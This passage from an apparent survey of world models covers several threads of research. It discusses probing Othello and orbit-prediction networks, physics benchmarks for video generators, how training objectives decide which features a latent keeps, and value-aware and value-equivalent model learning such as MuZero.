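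This can't fully explain the low Othello scores, though, because the network also failed to separate boards with different legal moves, which call for different forecasts. The transformer scored 0.624 over all pairs of different boards, almost the same as over pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare, about one in a hundred. The test also covers only a small part of the game. Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders, so that a network couldn't score well just by checking whether two lists contained the same moves.

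Prediction training did help the transformer learn a new task about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for a transformer without the earlier training. The network therefore contained information about the board that fine-tuning could use, but it did not tend to organise new learning around the board.

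### Boards and beliefs that probes can read

Earlier work on Othello had looked more favourable to prediction. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that a small nonlinear probe could read the contents of each square from its internal activity. They then altered that activity so that the probe read a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it used the representation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

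Neither result shows that the network applies the rules of Othello in any unified way. Karvonen, Rager and two co-authors (2024) studied how such a network computes the board and found what they called a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules for particular situations. This helps reconcile the earlier results with those of Vafa and colleagues. A probe can find the board if the network's activity encodes it anywhere, but fine-tuning on a hundred examples tends to rely on the most prominent features, which may be fragments such as "this corner is open".

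Networks trained on much smaller worlds have given cleaner results. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated sequences from processes with a few hidden states. Someone who knows the rules of such a process can update their belief about its hidden state after each token, as with the lamp and its possibly dead bulb. If there are three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one of the processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. The researchers trained a transformer on next-token prediction alone, then fitted a linear map from its internal activity to the correct beliefs, and the map reproduced the fractal.

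In a second process from that work, some belief states imply the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. Unlike the merged boards, these states remained distinct in the transformer's activity, although the information was spread over several layers. So next-token training doesn't always merge states that share a next step. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) later found that the first attention layer in such networks, which combines past tokens in parallel, makes only a partial version of the correct belief update, and later layers refine it. All of these worlds are tiny, and these results don't show whether a network with billions of parameters does anything similar with text or video.

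### Kepler's account or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) re-examined the orbits and traced the missing forces to particular choices in Vafa and colleagues' training setup.

The bins came first. Each of the 7,000 bins starts out with a random list of numbers, unrelated to the list for the bin next to it, and the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map of space will struggle to work out distances, and without distances it can't compute a force. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the map depended on the number of bins $V$ and the amount of data $D$ as

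$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes somewhat more than double the data to get an equally good map.

A network can avoid the problem by taking the coordinates as plain numbers and predicting the next position with squared error. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found out why. Without bins, small errors build up quickly in a rollout, and the planet often falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Their remedy was *noisy-context training*, which adds random noise to the past positions but keeps the target clean:

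$$L = \sum_t \big\| \vec r_{t+1} - f(\vec r_t + \sigma\vec\epsilon_t,\ \ldots,\ \vec r_0 + \sigma\vec\epsilon_0) \big\|^2.$$

Here $f$ is the network, each $\vec\epsilon$ is freshly drawn Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. Training with noise prepares the network for the small errors in its own outputs during a rollout. Moderate noise ($\sigma = 0.1$) gave the most accurate simulations. With well-chosen noise, networks using plain coordinates did better than those using bins at every data size Liu and colleagues tried.

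With both fixes, a network that received a long history still didn't represent forces precisely. Finally, Liu and colleagues changed the number of past positions the network received. They fitted linear probes for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, and took the best result from any layer.

| Past positions available | Force ($R^2$) | Ellipse parameters ($R^2$) | Error in predicted orbits |
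|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

A network given two positions encodes Newton's force almost perfectly in its activity, while one given a hundred encodes Kepler's ellipse. The second network predicts better, because an ellipse fitted to many noisy points is more reliable than a velocity estimated from two. So selecting by prediction error would favor the network that encodes Newton's force less well.

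Whether that would be a bad choice depends on what the model is for. The Keplerian account is correct within this data. A planet's motion in a plane can be described by four numbers giving its position and velocity, or by four giving the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse and the planet's place along it. Anyone who knows the star's mass can convert one set into the other, and astronomers use both. The second set makes the dynamics simpler, since only the planet's place along the ellipse changes.

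The two models predict different motion when something disturbs the planet. After a sudden push, a Newtonian model adds the change in velocity and keeps using the same rule. A model that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions would mix points from before and after the push until the old ones dropped out of its context. In the terms used for the lamp, the two models could have equal predictive accuracy and very different interventional accuracy. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to do better outside its training data, but they offer this as speculation and didn't test the effect of a push.

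Their evidence that the two-position network is Newtonian also has limits. It comes from linear probes, as the Othello boards did, and they didn't run the inductive bias probe on their own networks. For orbits there is a more specific worry. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \Delta t^2\,\vec a_t,$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. Rearranged, this makes the force roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions. If a network holds its two inputs and an accurate prediction of the next position, a linear probe can recover the force from them, whether or not the network computed the force as a step on the way.

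The two-position network also had an easier problem. Every star in Liu and colleagues' data has the same mass, so the planet's position determines its acceleration. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. Two planets can then have the same position and velocity but accelerate differently, so a network would need a third position to distinguish them. The right amount of history therefore depends on which relevant quantities are unobserved, and Liu and colleagues could choose it well because they already knew the law.

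### Physics in generated video

The orbit networks received coordinates, but a video generator also has to find the objects. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test of whether such a model also learns physical laws. They trained diffusion models from scratch on up to 3 million simulated videos of balls that roll, collide or fall. Given three frames of a ball in steady motion, the network trained on the most data continued the video with a velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measurement alone. When the ball's size or speed lay outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger network reduced it.

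New combinations of familiar objects were easier. Kang and colleagues made videos that each contained four objects from a set of eight, and held back 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Increasing the training data from 600,000 to 6 million videos cut the share of physically implausible results from 67 to 10 per cent.

The errors looked like imitation of the nearest training example. A network trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. One trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues found that colour most strongly determined which example the network imitated, followed by size, velocity and shape.

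Those were small networks from 2024. The large generators of 2026 produce far better images, but direct measurements of their physics are still poor. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, tested six of them with pairs of objects. Two blocks of different mass on identical ramps must reach the bottom together, for example, whatever the camera angle or frame rate. If $a$ and $b$ are two measurements that the law makes equal, the score is

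$$S = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{|a|+|b|}.$$

All six generators score around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. Wan2.2-14B did best on *Principia*, with an average of 0.419, roughly the score of a video in which one block takes almost four times as long as the other.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that larger networks aren't more physically consistent, but their results are mixed. Wan's average score rose from 0.205 with 5 billion parameters to 0.419 with 14 billion. Cosmos-2.5's rose only from 0.148 with 2 billion to 0.199 with 14 billion, and it got worse at bouncing balls. The momentum test only checks whether the correct one of two struck blocks slides farther, yet no generator scored above 0.08. Guessing would get the order right about half the time, so many of these videos probably fail for a more basic reason, such as not showing a proper collision.

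*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered more of physics, testing eight generators on 40 tasks. The best, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. Every generator scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels, but none scored above 15 on melting ice with a stone inside. The average score was 26.61 on free fall, where distance should grow with the square of time. All the free-fall videos passed the check for visual consistency, which contributes 12 to 15 points to each score, so they earned only about 14 to 17 per cent of the remaining points, which are for physics. The measuring method doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since simulated videos with correct physics scored 97.53. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), human experts examined videos of physical processes from five generators and found at least one physical glitch in 83.3 per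 cent of those with a third-person view and 93.5 per cent of those with a first-person view.

A video generator might produce plausible motion and still not respond when conditions change. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting a value for gravity, friction or speed in the prompt, then running the same scene in a physics simulator at many values to find the one that best matched the generated video. Across ten generators, the recovered gravity had almost no relation to the requested gravity, with rank correlations between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. One video prompted with the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², best matched a simulation at 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than the Earth's gravity.

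Li and colleagues also used pairs of videos in which a small change should flip the outcome, such as whether a sliding book has enough speed to tip a can onto a shelf. A generator that ignores the speed gets one video of each pair right and never both. The best generator got both right in 42.1 per cent of the cases that could be judged. MiniMax-H3 got about two-thirds of single videos right near the point where the outcome flips, but got both right in only about a fifth of pairs. Fine-tuning on simulated videos with known parameters reduced the errors, even for kinds of interaction not in the fine-tuning data. Some of the failure may therefore come from difficulty connecting a number in the prompt to motion on the screen.

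### A law without its starting state

*Principia* and the *Last Exam* both give a generator one image and a text prompt, and score the resulting video. A bad score could mean that the network hasn't learned the law, or that it misjudged the starting state, for example whether an object in a still image is moving. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities using a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake.

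They fine-tuned six large video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of such lamps, with a relative of the diffusion loss that contains no physics. A real pendulum's period grows slightly with the size of the swing. If $T_n$ is the period for tiny swings and $\theta_0$ is the largest angle in radians,

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right).$$

A pendulum's period is 7.1 per cent longer for swings of 60 degrees than for swings of 10 degrees. In the training videos, this effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement. How much a feature must contribute to the loss before a network learns it is a separate question.

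Li and colleagues then released the lamp from large angles, with no earthquake. When the generators received two seconds of a true swing that ended at the release point, five of the six lengthened the period, as a real pendulum does at large angles. Most of the effect remained when Li and colleagues substituted a false history in which the period didn't depend on the size of the swing, so the generators weren't simply copying the period they had received. From a single image, only Wan reproduced the effect, in three of four runs. Hunyuan left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees, though it had swung the lamp correctly when given two seconds of history.

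So a network can reproduce a law and still make a video that violates it, because it started from the wrong state. The scores on *Principia* and the *Last Exam* still count against the models, since a simulator that can't start from a still image is of limited use, but we can't infer from them how much of the law is missing. The lamp generators also had an advantage, because Li and colleagues had trained them on thousands of videos of this one kind of system.

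The lamps also provide some evidence of interventional accuracy. In 63 tests, Li and colleagues halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through, and Wan's lamp responded accurately in 60. Wan also gave lamps shorter or longer than any in training roughly the right period, rather than the period of the most similar lamp in training. This differs from the imitation that Kang and colleagues saw.

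Wan's earlier training on ordinary video may explain the difference. Li and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on the same lamp videos. On validation cases, these networks had only about half of Wan's error, and with two seconds of history they reproduced the lengthening period. But as with the orbits, the networks with lower prediction error did worse outside their training data. They extrapolated to new lamp lengths in fewer than half of the tests, while Wan did so in all of them. When a scene contained three hanging objects, both networks merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training video.

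Brief events were harder than steady motion. Another experiment used a rocking block that should lose speed each time it strikes the floor. In Wan's videos, the loss was 31% of the correct amount. Starting from the true history reduced the error in the block's path by about a fifth, but the loss of speed was still less than half the correct amount.

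## Which features of the world does a loss reward a model for representing?

The lengthening of a lamp's swing at large angles accounted for less than one per cent of its motion, and the rocking block lost speed only briefly, when it struck the floor. An engineer would care about both effects, but predicting them correctly lowers a network's training loss very little.

The benefit of representing a feature has an exact definition. Let $Z$ be what a network already represents, $F$ a further feature and $Y$ the thing it has to predict. Under log loss, adding $F$ lowers the best achievable loss by the conditional mutual information

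$$I(Y;F\mid Z) = H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y\mid Z,F),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$. Under squared error, the corresponding quantity is the drop in the remaining variance of $Y$. How much $F$ matters to anyone appears in neither. A perfect predictor would use every feature with a gain above zero, but a real network has limited size and training time, and may never learn the ones with small gains.

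In images, how much the loss falls when a model represents a feature depends heavily on how many pixels the feature covers. Suppose a ball changes the brightness of 64 pixels by 1 unit each, and a fluttering curtain changes 10,000 pixels by 0.1 units each. Squared error adds up over pixels, so leaving out the ball adds $64 \times 1^2 = 64$ to the loss and leaving out the curtain adds $10{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 100$. Representing the curtain therefore reduces the loss more, even if the video shows a game in which only the ball affects the score.

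Motion can also account for only a small part of the loss. In *VideoJAM*, Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025) compared a video generator's loss on 35,000 training videos with its loss on the same videos with their frames shuffled. The two losses were nearly the same over the first 60 of the 100 steps in which the generator turns noise into video, although those steps determine the coarse motion. When they trained the generator to also predict how far each pixel moves, shuffling raised its loss sharply. Part of that rise may come from the added motion term itself, but the generated motion also became more coherent.

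### Copying the last frame

A network that predicts the next frame can do well by copying the current one. When a sharp-edged object moves at constant speed, the area that changes between frames is proportional to the time between them, so copying leaves only about a quarter as much error at 50 frames per second as at 12. Learning the dynamics can reduce the error by no more than that remaining amount.

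Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Next Forcing*, studied this shortcut in a model that generates video in short chunks and chooses robot actions along with it. They added small modules that predict one, two and three chunks further ahead, where copying works less well, and let the error from these modules train the main network too. They tested the result on 50 simulated two-armed tasks with randomly placed objects:

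| Frames per second | Training steps | Success, next chunk only | Success, with later chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 31.9% | 61.6% |
| 50 | 50,000 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| 12 | best reported | 91.8% | 93.5% |

The copying explanation predicts the larger benefit at 50 frames per second. A smaller experiment of theirs also supports it. The original model trained with noise added to some of its past frames, which makes them less useful to copy, and removing that noise cut its success rate from 75.6 to 69.8 per cent. But success rates are only indirect evidence about copying, and the extra modules also give the network more training signal per video.

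### Changing what the network has to predict

Predicting further ahead keeps the same kind of target. Researchers can also change the target, which changes the features that lower the loss.

| Objective | What the network predicts | Features that lower the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The current frame, from its own latent | Those that change many pixels by a lot |
| Pixel prediction | The next frame, from the current latent and action | Those that also help determine many pixels of the next frame |
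| Latent prediction | The next latent, from the current latent and action | Those that make the next latent easier to predict |
| Contrastive prediction | Which of several candidates is the true next frame or latent | Those that link the present to its own future and not to others |
| Inverse dynamics | The action, from the latents before and after it | Those that show what the agent did |

The toy experiment by Scardecchia and Yang, with two signal coordinates among 100 of noise, fits this table. The signal makes up only about 2 per cent of what reconstruction has to recover, so a latent with room for ten numbers can fill up with noise without increasing the loss. With reconstruction alone, the encoder recovered the signal only when its latent was nearly as large as the observation. The contrastive loss did not reward keeping the noise, because fresh noise does not help predict the next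 observation. With both losses, the encoder recovered the signal at every latent size from 10 to 100.

Scardecchia and Yang then used videos of a real robot arm. They took a general-purpose image encoder and decoder, continued training them with different objectives, and trained the same video world model on each set of latents. To compare the objectives fairly, they stopped training each encoder when it reached the same reconstruction error. The errors below are squared pixel errors, multiplied by 1,000.

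| Added to reconstruction | Encoder updates | Error on other robot setups | Error late in long rollouts | Error with 2 sampling steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,400 | 33.87 | 33.26 | 15.95 |
| Pixel prediction | 8,900 | 34.23 | 32.63 | 14.53 |
| Contrastive prediction | 96,000 | 31.23 | 31.50 | 12.38 |
| Latent prediction | 156,500 | 29.14 | 30.04 | 12.36 |

A diffusion model produces each frame through rounds of noise removal called sampling steps, so a simulation with fewer steps takes less computation. Latent prediction cut the error by 22.5 per cent with two steps and by 14 per cent on other robot setups, but by only 3 per cent under ordinary conditions. Predicting future pixels barely helped, probably because the next frame is mostly a copy of the current one, so predicting its pixels rewards much the same features as reconstruction. Consistent with this, latent prediction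 reduced the number of independent directions needed to describe 95 per cent of the latents' variation from 388 to 177, while pixel prediction raised it to 445.

Latent prediction needed about 35 times as many encoder updates as reconstruction alone, because predictable latents tend to leave out detail that the decoder needs. Scardecchia and Yang reduced this problem by giving the decoder an earlier frame, so that the latent has to carry only what has changed. They then gave every encoder the same 80,000 updates and also tried inverse dynamics. With the new decoder and either latent prediction or inverse dynamics, errors on other robot setups and late in long rollouts were 15 to 24 per cent lower than with standard training. The decoder alone accounted for part of this reduction. The world models reached the baseline's final perceptual quality 7.6 times sooner with latent prediction and 8.8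 times sooner with inverse dynamics, but by plain pixel error the speed-ups were only 1.2 and 1.8 times. Their perceptual error with two sampling steps was lower than the baseline's with ten.

Scardecchia and Yang also tested whether the simulations could stand in for a real robot. They ran three robot control programs inside each world model on 17 tasks, used a vision-language model to judge whether the programs succeeded, and compared the success rates with those on real robots. With ten sampling steps, the correlation was 0.62 for latent prediction, 0.57 for inverse dynamics and 0.51 for the baseline. These differences are small enough to be chance. With two steps, the correlations were 0.67, 0.51 and 0.21. The baseline fell so far because it ranked two of the three programs in the wrong order. These correlations come from one training run of each model, so they don't show how much the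 results would vary between runs.

### Important features that nobody can predict

Predictability is still a proxy for importance, because a feature can matter a great deal without being predictable. Pendharkar (2026) built a world with such a feature in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*. Each observation is a 12-by-12 image with a moving background and a 3-by-3 patch in one corner that is either on or off. The agent earns a reward when its action matches the patch, but the patch changes at random and the agent can't influence it.

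A linear probe could read the patch every time from a latent trained by reconstruction. From a latent trained by latent prediction, it was right 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Encoding the patch would raise the latent-prediction loss, because the next latent would then include a value as unpredictable as a coin flip. Enlarging the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the probe's accuracy only to 56 per cent. In a similar world, Pendharkar made the patch more likely to keep its value from one step to the next, and latent prediction began to retain it, although the patch's importance for the reward hadn't changed.

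Training the network to predict reward as well made it represent the patch fully again, but it still left out features that didn't affect reward. Reward labels on only 2 per cent of the steps raised the probe's accuracy to 77 per cent. Reconstruction did well here partly because the patch fills 6 per cent of the image, compared with 0.1 per cent for the ball in the earlier example.

Inverse dynamics also did not retain the patch, with an accuracy of 52 per cent, because the agent's random actions neither affected it nor depended on it. This objective can be very effective for features that the agent controls. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, trained probes to read a robot's movements from pairs of successive latents. Encoders built for reconstruction had some of the best image quality, but the probes did worse on them than a constant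 guess. On five other encoders with almost identical image quality, the probes' $R^2$ scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.84. Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, compared six encoders and likewise concluded that visual fidelity alone is a poor basis for choosing a robot world model.

Yeom and colleagues then trained V-JEPA 2 further on inverse dynamics, which raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 0.455 to 0.863. When they shuffled the actions so that each pair of frames came with the wrong one, the score fell to 0.184, so the gain came from the correct pairing rather than from extra training alone. But the probe tests for what inverse dynamics trains, so a high score was to be expected. Using the improved latents to help train a robot controller didn't clearly improve overall success under changed conditions.

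Action prediction does less well in a world where actions have less visible effects. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) compared agents in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. An agent whose world model learned by predicting actions and values scored 7.3 per cent, against 14.5 per cent for one that used reconstruction and 16.2 per cent for one that used latent prediction. Hauri and Zenke suggest that the action signal in Crafter is too weak. Their latent-prediction agent also learned from reward, and its score fell to 12.7 per cent when they stopped reward prediction from shaping the latent.

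### What a network could store and what it does store

When a feature is missing from a latent, the cause may lie in the data, the loss or the course of training. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, separates these cases with three terms:

- *Reachability* means that the training data contain enough information to identify the feature.
- *Admission* means that a probe can recover it from the trained latent, above a threshold fixed in advance.
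- *Assignment* concerns features that the network could get from more than one source, such as a single frame or a pattern over time, and means which source it actually uses.

The clearest example of a feature that a network fails to represent, even though it can be recovered from the inputs, is a coefficient like the 0.9 in the autoregression discussed earlier. In Vakalis's synthetic world, the coefficient stays fixed during an episode and differs between episodes. It shows only in the relation between successive frames, and a simple regression on the products of successive frames recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.81. Five networks were trained on next-token prediction with the same frames, and probes recovered the coefficient no better than chance from any part of their state.

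Vakalis wrote the rules of this world, so the possible gain can be calculated exactly. On the affected part of the observation, a predictor that infers the coefficient from the whole history has a log loss 0.041 to 0.045 lower than one that uses only the current frame. The affected part is one of seven, so the average gain per token is about 0.006, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the total loss.

Vakalis then attached a *head*, a small output network, and trained it to predict the coefficient from the state. With the same architecture, data and number of steps, one run now stored the coefficient, and a probe recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.78. A second run memorised its training episodes instead and learned the coefficient only when Vakalis gave the head's loss ten times the weight. The second run's next-token loss then rose by 0.014, more than twice the reduction that perfect use of the coefficient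 could have achieved.

Vakalis carried out this exploratory analysis in one environment after a planned test had failed to find the coefficient, so it doesn't establish 0.3 per cent as a general threshold. In a different synthetic world, a network learned a fixed parameter from patterns over time, with no reward or special head. The lamp generators also learned the lengthening of the swing, though the lengthening's small share of the motion isn't directly comparable with a share of the loss.

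How much a source of information lowers the loss also fails to predict whether a network will use it. In another experiment, a network could find a parameter either directly in each frame or, with more difficulty, from the way a system responded to known pushes. Vakalis measured how much the training loss rose without each source, and chose one setting where removing the frame information raised it more and another where removing the pushes did. Vakalis predicted before training that the network would switch sources between the settings, but every run used the frames in both. The network could have used the pushes, because when Vakalis removed the information from the frames, a probe recovered the parameter from the remaining source with an $R^2$ of 0.90.

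The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but frames may be quicker to learn from, and a network that already has the parameter may gain little by working it out again. Chance also matters near the point where a network begins to use the harder source. Of 20 runs with the same architecture, data and training schedule, nine crossed the threshold for storing the parameter from that source.

### One target, one direction

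A prediction head can restore a missing feature, but how much of the state it restores depends on what the head has to predict. Vakalis tested this with four slowly changing hidden numbers that together determine part of a 64-by-64 image, while a distracting pattern dominates the rest. The four numbers can be recovered from the image with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, but a model trained to reconstruct the image mostly encodes the distracting pattern in its latent.

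A probe recovered the four-number state with an $R^2$ of 0.765 when the head predicted all four numbers, but only 0.10 when the head predicted a single value, a fixed weighted sum of the four. In the single-value case, the probe recovered the weighted sum itself with an $R^2$ of 0.49. If the four numbers are independent and vary equally, recovering the sum that well would by itself give an $R^2$ of about 0.12 for the full state, so the network had learned little beyond its target.

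Those two heads also differed in form, so Vakalis ran a more controlled test that varied only the number of independent targets. If $L$ is the list of hidden numbers and the target is $Y = U^\top L$, the *supervision rank* is

$$r_{\text{sup}} = \operatorname{rank}(U^\top \Sigma_L U),$$

where $\Sigma_L$ is the covariance of $L$. In words, it is the number of targets left after discarding any that the others already determine. Predicting the same sum four times gives a rank of one, while predicting four different sums can give a rank of four. The training loss is a single number in both cases.

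Training on targets of rank one, two, three or four led the network to store that many directions of the state. Putting more weight on a single target didn't add a second direction, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect. On average, the network stored the same number of directions when the targets went through the part that predicts value, although the probe recovered the state less accurately.

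A linear target can provably constrain no more directions than its rank. In these small worlds, networks with nonlinear heads stored exactly that many, but this result depends on a linear probe and a chosen threshold. A single reward need not have a rank of one, because a reward that depends nonlinearly on the state can involve several directions.

The count applies only to features that the rest of the training leaves out. In a control task where every frame showed all four numbers, a model trained on reconstruction alone stored all four. An agent trained with a single reward then earned at least 90 per cent as much as one trained on the full set of targets. Where reconstruction fails, matching a larger family of value functions can supply the missing directions. What value equivalence requires of a model therefore depends on which values it has to match.

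## Should a model be trained to be accurate or to be useful to a planner?

Many world models serve a planner, a program that simulates candidate actions in the model and picks those with the best predicted outcome. If training a network to match value functions can make it store the parts of the state that matter for its tasks, engineers could train the model only to match those functions and stop training it to predict everything else. One reason to do this is evidence that better predictions don't reliably lead to better plans.

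### Higher likelihood, lower reward

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure as two separate optimisations. The model is first trained to maximise the likelihood of the observed next states, and is then used to find the actions with the highest predicted reward. The reward is not used in the first step, and Lambert and colleagues call the resulting problem *objective mismatch*.

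To measure it, they trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They computed the likelihood each model assigned to three kinds of data and correlated it with the reward a planner earned using that model.

| Data used to score the model | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
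| The learning agent's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The bottom row is the least surprising, because a planner that keeps the pole upright gains little from accurate predictions about a pole that has already fallen. But the correlations are also modest in the regions that good controllers visit. The 0.07 for half cheetah needs some caution, because some runs failed early and never recovered, which split the rewards into two clusters.

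Lambert and colleagues then deliberately searched for changes that would lower a good model's reward without lowering its likelihood. They started with a cartpole model whose planner earned a reward of 176, and changed only the model's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that a model can match a good model's likelihood and still be worse for planning, though a deliberate search doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

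Their remedy was to give more weight to training examples close to an expert's trajectory, which helped when data were scarce. But this requires knowing a near-optimal trajectory in advance, and models trained only on data very close to that trajectory did badly once the controller strayed from it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) also reports that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions.

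A planner with the true transition kernel and enough computation would find the best plan, so the mismatch between accuracy and usefulness to a planner arises only when the model is imperfect. Two imperfect models with the same average error can lead to plans of very different quality, depending on where the errors occur.

### Measuring an error by its effect on value

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a loss for deciding which errors matter. They called log loss "an overkill" because it ignores the decision problem. A planner that works with values uses the kernel only to compute the expected value of the next state, so the loss can compare that quantity alone. For a set $\mathcal V$ of value functions, the *value-aware loss* at state $s$ and action $a$ is the worst-case gap

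$$\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\left|\sum_{s'}\big[P^*(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,v(s')\right|.$$

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup in a room where a television is on. At each step the television shows one picture with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, but the model gives each a probability of 0.5. This mistake adds 0.37 to the log loss. The robot's grasp succeeds with probability 0.9, but the model gives it 0.8, which adds only 0.037. If the model has the capacity to correct only one of these mistakes, correcting the television reduces the log loss ten times as much as correcting the grasp. Now suppose holding the cup is worth 10 and not holding it is worth 0, whatever is on the screen. The value-aware loss is then 1 for the grasp and 0 for the television.

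A low log loss is still sufficient for accurate values. If every value lies between 0 and $V_{\max}$, a standard inequality gives

$$\left|\mathbb E_{P^*}[v]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[v]\right|\le V_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^*\,\|\,\hat P)}.$$

This limits the error in the grasp's value to 1.4, not far above the true error of 1. For the television, the limit is 4.3, although the true error is zero. Log loss limits the error in values, but it also penalizes prediction errors that don't affect those values.

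How much a model must get right under the value-aware loss depends on the set $\mathcal V$. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a link between the worst case over all functions that change gradually with the state and the *Wasserstein distance*, the least work needed to reshape one probability distribution into another. With a set that broad, the television matters again, because some functions in the set depend on the screen.

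Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this dependence into a definition. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ of the state, planning repeatedly computes

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in the sets.

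Adding policies or functions shrinks the set of models that match the environment, until only the true one is left. In a world with 100 states, the kernel has 99 free probabilities for each state and action. Each function fixes one weighted average of them, much as each independent target fixed one direction of the latent in Vakalis's experiments. Ten functions leave most of the kernel undetermined. Determining all of it takes about a hundred independent functions, with policies that together try every action.

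That freedom is useful when the model is too small to represent the whole environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. They also limited the capacity of models for a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and cartpole, and trained them on data from random actions. Value-equivalence training led to better policies than maximum likelihood, especially when the limits were tight.

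### MuZero and what its loss ignores

The best-known system trained in this way is MuZero, a program from DeepMind that matched or beat the best earlier systems at Go, chess and Atari video games. It encodes the current observation as a latent $z^0$, then applies its dynamics network to the next $K$ actions from a recorded game, producing latents $z^1$ to $z^K$. Leaving out a term for predicting which moves its search will choose, a simplified version of its loss is

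$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(V_{t+k}-v(z^k)\big)^2+\big(r_{t+k}-\tilde r(z^k)\big)^2.$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward the agent actually received, and $V_{t+k}$ is a value target built from the next few real rewards and an estimate of what follows them. The network's predictions of these are $\tilde r$ and $v$. No term in the loss compares $z^k$ with the encoding of what the agent later saw, so nothing in training pushes the latent to hold information that doesn't help predict reward, value or moves.

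Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) proved in *Proper Value Equivalence* that if a model gives every policy its correct value, any plan that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The model can still be wrong about everything that doesn't affect value, such as how the television behaves. One of their models of the four-room maze let the agent move diagonally, which the real maze doesn't allow, but it still gave every policy the correct value because its errors cancelled out.

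Grimm and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption, lowering MuZero's loss reduces the model's value error for one policy, the one currently choosing the moves. This is weaker than their condition for guaranteeing optimal planning, which requires correct values for every deterministic policy. If the model misjudges even one policy, that policy might be the best one, and the planner might reject it. They stored some of MuZero's earlier policies and trained the model to match those policies' values too, which gave a small but significant improvement across 57 Atari games.

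A value-aware loss can also favour a wrong model when the model is random. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, analysed the common practice of drawing one next state from the model and comparing its value with that of the real next state. For the robot's grasp, let $p$ be the model's probability of success. The average squared difference is

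$$100\,(p-0.9)^2+100\,p(1-p)+9.$$

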